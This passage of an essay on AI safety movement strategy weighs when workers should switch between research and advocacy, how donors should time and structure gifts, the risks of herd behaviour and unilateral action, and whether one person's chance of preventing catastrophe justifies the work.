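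Researchers at AI companies have another reason to act soon. Taylor and MacAskill point out in their Forethought note that the AI safety community is closely connected to today's leading AI projects and will probably lose influence if governments take over those projects or the lead moves to China. A safety researcher whose managers listen to her now may not have that influence in 2035.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd encourages people to ask when their own impact will peak, rather than exactly when AGI will arrive.

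Skill matters as well as seniority. With 25 advocates and 75 researchers, an average person does three times as much good in advocacy. A researcher who is five times as productive as the average researcher, but only an average advocate, should stay in research. One who is only twice as productive should move. But if 15 others move first, the advantage of advocacy falls to 1.5 times, and she should stay too. The researchers who give up least by moving should therefore go first, and the rest should check whether advocates are still as scarce before following.

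Some people don't fit this model because they make everyone around them more productive. In *tlevin's Quick takes*, Levin asks whether a newcomer to a crowded field might be a "force multiplier" instead of one more worker with diminishing returns. He would drop neglectedness from such decisions and judge work by its importance and tractability. Michael Dickens replied that he still considers neglectedness a strong guide.

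In the example of 100 people, an ordinary worker should pay close attention to the split between research and advocacy. But a manager who makes all 75 researchers 5% more productive adds about 0.049 to the total benefit, compared with 0.039 for one extra advocate. She would add the same 0.049 by making all 25 advocates 5% more productive. If returns are logarithmic and research and advocacy are equally important, her choice doesn't depend on the split, so she should go wherever she can improve people's work the most.

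Such people seem scarce. Todd told Qureshi that when 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers impactful, many said their biggest shortages were in operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. An experienced manager may not need to decide whether advocacy or research matters more before finding a useful job.

### Donors

Taylor and MacAskill advise donors to focus on later timelines than workers should, because money takes time to turn into useful work. If AI comes soon, the field will probably be short of skilled people rather than money. They doubt that donors could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before new projects had time to grow or new researchers to train.

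Longer timelines give donors more time to expand their grants gradually. They also make it more likely that, for an extended period, donors can pay for AI workers as good as human researchers and keep them under control. Once an AI can do a particular job, a donor could hire as many copies as she could afford, without finding and training each one.

Unlike most workers, a donor can easily divide her resources. Suppose she can find good uses for only a fifth of her money today, but could use all of it well in five years. Spending the fifth now does 2 units of good. Saving everything would do 10 units if AI hasn't arrived by then, but on the shorter timelines there is only a one-in-four chance of that, so she can expect 2.5. If she spends a fifth now and saves the rest, she can expect 4 units (2 plus a quarter of 8), more than either option alone.

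A donor saving for later timelines should own assets besides shares in today's leading AI companies. Taylor and MacAskill note that these shares are most valuable if AI comes soon, and may lose much of their value if progress stalls or new companies take the lead. If she held only these shares, she would be richest when she had least time to spend the money, and might be much poorer in the 2030s, when she could have used it best.

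The shortage of good opportunities is mainly a problem for very large donors. Todd mentions that METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take about four to seven and a half years. More money might help METR hire, but it could still struggle to find the right people. Someone with $50,000 to give doesn't have to worry about whether the field can absorb tens of billions, and may do best to fund a good project that could start tomorrow.

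Tax rules can also give donors with the same beliefs different incentives. In the United States, gifts to political campaigns and to advocacy organisations registered under section 501(c)(4) aren't tax-deductible. Levin, posting as tlevin, points out that donors can't use a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable gifts, to support them either. He thinks some large donors are wrong to stick to deductible gifts by default.

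Suppose one donor pays 40% tax on her last dollar of income and another pays 20%. A deductible gift of $100,000 to a research charity costs the first donor $60,000 and the second $80,000. At those same costs, the first could give a lobbying group only $60,000 and the second $80,000. If the movement needs both research and lobbying, the first donor should pay for the research and the second for the lobbying. A donor with money already in a donor-advised fund has an even stronger reason to leave the lobbying to others.

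### When many people act on the same estimate

People who respond separately to the same news can easily overshoot. If all 75 researchers in the example learn on the same day that advocacy is three times as useful, each has a good reason to switch, but none can see how many others are switching too. Advocacy may be overcrowded by the time anyone updates the headcount.

If the researchers couldn't talk to each other, each could roll a die and move to advocacy on a one or a two. About 25 would move, give or take four. It would be better to announce their plans and let those who fit advocacy best go first. Employers and donors can help because they see many applications and can tell people when a field is filling up.

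Changing timeline estimates create a similar problem. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why so many AI experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year. By the time he published it, expert opinion was already shifting back toward shorter timelines. Somebody who left a lobbying job for a long research project when timelines lengthened, and returned when they shortened, might have spent most of the year changing jobs. If each move takes six months away from useful work, two moves use up a year, half the time available to someone who expects AI in two years.

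Agreement among many people is also less reassuring when they all rely on the same few forecasters. If ten forecasters typically miss by ten years and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by about three years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average typically misses by about nine years, so consulting all ten is little better than consulting one.

AI safety seems vulnerable to what Greenblatt calls "deference cascades", in which people copy each other's estimates and mistake the result for independent agreement. Levin says he basically defers to Greenblatt on AI timelines, and he also takes his figures for decision importance from Greenblatt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt says he tries to avoid these cascades by usually giving probabilities close to his own view, before adjusting for other people's.

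A movement can protect itself against a shared mistake by supporting some work that most of its members consider badly timed. If nearly everyone expects AI by 2028 and they are wrong, the few people who spent those years founding a research field or building links with Chinese scientists may prove to be the most useful. A person has enough reason to choose such slow work if they are unusually good at it or expect AI slightly later than their colleagues do.

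### Bold acts by the most optimistic

A researcher who wrongly moves into advocacy mostly wastes her own time, but a group that wrongly attacks a senator, blocks a road or announces a date for the end of the world can damage everyone else's work. If any group can do this without the others' consent, whichever group is most optimistic about the result effectively decides for all of them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how this can happen even if every group wants only the common good. Suppose N groups each estimate the value of a campaign, and each will run it if its own estimate is above zero. The true value is V, the groups' errors are independent, and F(−V) is the chance that one group's error is too small to make a harmful campaign look good. The chance that at least one group runs it is:

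1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the campaign is harmful, and the harm is as large as the typical error. A single group would run it about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one runs it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Even though no group is biased or reckless, having more groups raises the chance that one makes a large enough mistake to run the campaign.

A group can allow for this without talking to the others. Before acting, it should assume that it is the most optimistic group and ask whether the campaign still looks good. In one version of the model, where good and bad campaigns are equally common, each of four groups should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error. Talking first is usually better, although some groups may not know who else is considering the same campaign.

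Research has the same problem as advocacy. If ten researchers decide to keep secret a way to defeat AI companies' safeguards and an eleventh publishes it, none of the eleven can take it back.

The opposite mistake happens when any group can stop the others. If four organisations will endorse a bill only when all of them agree, and the bill is as good as the harmful campaign was bad, there is a 50% chance that at least one refuses. A movement that required unanimity for every public statement would miss many opportunities, although it would also avoid some disasters.

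Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history as a whole doesn't support their call for more conformity. People who act without permission sometimes expose dangers that everyone else is ignoring. The first people to warn about superintelligence would probably have kept quiet if they had waited for most of their colleagues to agree.

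Forecasters should think independently to avoid shared errors, but groups planning a risky campaign should give weight to what others think, to avoid acting recklessly. They can do both if each group writes down its own estimate before hearing the others', and the groups then use the average to decide on anything that could harm them all. For ordinary work that puts nobody else at risk, a group can follow its own judgment.

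### One person's chance of making a difference

Thornley (2026) explains in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* why a high p(doom) doesn't by itself show that working on AI risk is worthwhile. In a Pascal's mugging, somebody asks for your money and promises an enormous benefit that he almost certainly can't deliver. If the benefit is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability that he'll deliver it seems to show that you should pay.

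In Thornley's story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't change the result. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety should likewise consider her chance of preventing a catastrophe, which may be very small even if the risk of catastrophe is substantial.

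The formula for small shifts in log-odds shows that we can learn little about this from p(doom). Suppose one person's career lowers the log-odds of doom by 0.0001. If the risk is 50%, she has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. At 5% or 95%, the chance is about 1 in 210,000, and at 99% it is about 1 in a million.

Thornley still thinks the chance is high enough to justify the work, since his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. A rough calculation partly supports this. If the field's roughly 1,100 workers together lowered the risk by one percentage point a year, the average worker would have a 1 in 110,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe each year. A newcomer's chance would probably be lower if returns diminish.

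People take chances of that size seriously in other parts of life. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that we routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Its examples include airline pilots, who train for emergencies they will probably never face.

A commenter under Thornley's post replied that p(doom) matters more when we ask what society should do, because governments could plausibly reduce a high risk a great deal. Another pointed out that many small chances can add up. If 10,000 people each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, together they could lower the risk by about ten percentage points, so it would be wrong for all of them to do nothing because each one's chance was tiny. But the chances add up like this only if additional people are still useful and don't all make the same mistake.

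People can also make a catastrophe more likely. If someone has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, her expected effect is only a fifth of what it would be if she were certain to help. This applies to a lobbyist who might provoke a backlash and to a researcher whose discovery might speed up AI development, so both should spend some time finding out whether their work is likely to lower the risk or raise it.

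Advocates may find it harder than researchers to tell whether they have achieved anything. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings in Congress without getting its licensing bill passed. Given that record, another commenter on the post seems to overstate the case in claiming that one conversation with a policymaker or their staff is far more effective than almost anything else a person can do. Most of these conversations probably change nothing, a few might change a vote, and the advocate may never learn which. A researcher can see whether an experiment worked. Someone who needs regular evidence of progress to stay motivated therefore has a good reason to choose research, even if the movement needs more advocates.
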